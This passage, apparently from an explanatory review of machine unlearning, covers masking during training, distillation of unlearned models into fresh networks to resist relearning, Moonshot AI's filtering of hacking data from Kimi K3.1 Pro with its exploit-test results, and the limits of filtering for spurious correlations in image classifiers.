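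The deletion was also hard to undo with further training. When trained on a mixture of biology and other text, the masked model took 350 steps to match an ordinary model on biology. The models trained on filtered data took 325 or 350 steps, while a model unlearned with RMU took 50. Some of the masked model's resistance may come from being slightly worse in general. In the later stages, it relearned biology about as fast as an undertrained model that had used the weaker filter and was equally good at other subjects.

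These models are far smaller than leading ones, but they are evidence that a network doesn't have to store everything diffusely. When training restricts where a network stores knowledge, a developer can later delete much of it by location, with modest drawbacks.

Neither paper tested masking on a spurious feature like the colored patches in the skin-lesion data. That would be harder, because a patch appears in the same photograph as a lesion, while much of the biology in Wikipedia is in its own articles. If the benign images with patches could update only the reserved neurons, those neurons would also store what the network learned about benign lesions from those images, and deleting them would remove that knowledge along with the spurious correlation. To avoid this, the developer would need masks for parts of an image.

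### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Masking has to happen during training, so for a model that is already trained, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use distillation in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. Their first experiment shows why the starting weights matter. They trained one model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's outputs in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

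Both students matched the oracle almost perfectly. But when the researchers trained them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model learned it quickly, while the other took about as long as the oracle. Two models can therefore give nearly the same outputs but differ greatly in what their weights retain. This supports the view that unlearning often fails because its objectives measure only a model's behavior.

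Developers don't have an oracle in practice, so Lee and colleagues used models that had gone through ordinary unlearning instead. New student models trained to copy these resisted relearning much better than the unlearned models themselves, and in some cases almost as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data.

Training a fresh student on a large model's outputs is expensive. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues start from a damaged copy of the unlearned model instead of a random network:

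damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random weights

If α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a small random amount. Distillation then repairs the useful abilities. A larger α slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and took 60–80% of the computation. The method needed labels for only 0.01% of the original training data.

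On a larger existing model, Gemma-2-2B, this treatment made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but the score on a broad exam benchmark fell by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect that distillation didn't repair the model enough, since it used only 0.015% as much data as the original training. The student's performance also depends on the teacher's. In an arithmetic test, distillation worked less well after one unlearning method left the teacher with only 62% accuracy on the skills it was meant to keep.

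Distillation into a fresh network might also eliminate the background information that last-layer retraining leaves in the earlier layers, because the student doesn't start with the old weights. But the student would need training images in which bird and background vary independently. On the original Waterbirds images, even a perfect teacher would answer "waterbird" mostly when there was water in the picture, so the student could learn the shortcut again from correct answers.

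### Abilities that follow from general skill

Filtering has a different limit when the unwanted ability depends on skills that the developer wants to keep. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model whose weights it planned to publish. To limit misuse, it removed material on cyberattacks from the training data. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) adds that it also removed such material from the environments used for reinforcement learning, while keeping general coding skills. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

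| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts removed only 9.5 points of a 57.2-point improvement, about a sixth. They doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model was still far better at exploiting flaws than its predecessor.

The most likely explanation is that hacking relies heavily on ordinary programming. To exploit a flaw, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out how it handles unexpected input, and test its guesses. Finding and fixing bugs takes the same skills, so training on general coding would improve both.

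The filter may also have missed some material, and the model may have learned about attacks in earlier training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more training, so removing data from the later training couldn't erase what K3 had already learned. That earlier knowledge can't explain the result alone, because K3 solved only a third of the tasks, but it may have become more useful as the model's general skill improved.

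Cloud and colleagues make a similar point about biological weapons, which require much ordinary biological knowledge. A filter narrow enough to preserve the model's knowledge of biology may leave it knowing enough to build a weapon, while a broader filter would make it useless for biology. They add that this tradeoff may not be entirely avoidable. The overlap is in the tasks themselves, as it is with reckless medical advice and a reckless persona.

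Filtering should work better against many spurious correlations than against hacking, because a network cannot infer these correlations from its general skills. For example, nothing a network learns about melanoma implies that a colored patch means a benign lesion, so a network that never sees the two together has no basis for linking them. Filtering would still have to remove nearly all the images that show the two together.
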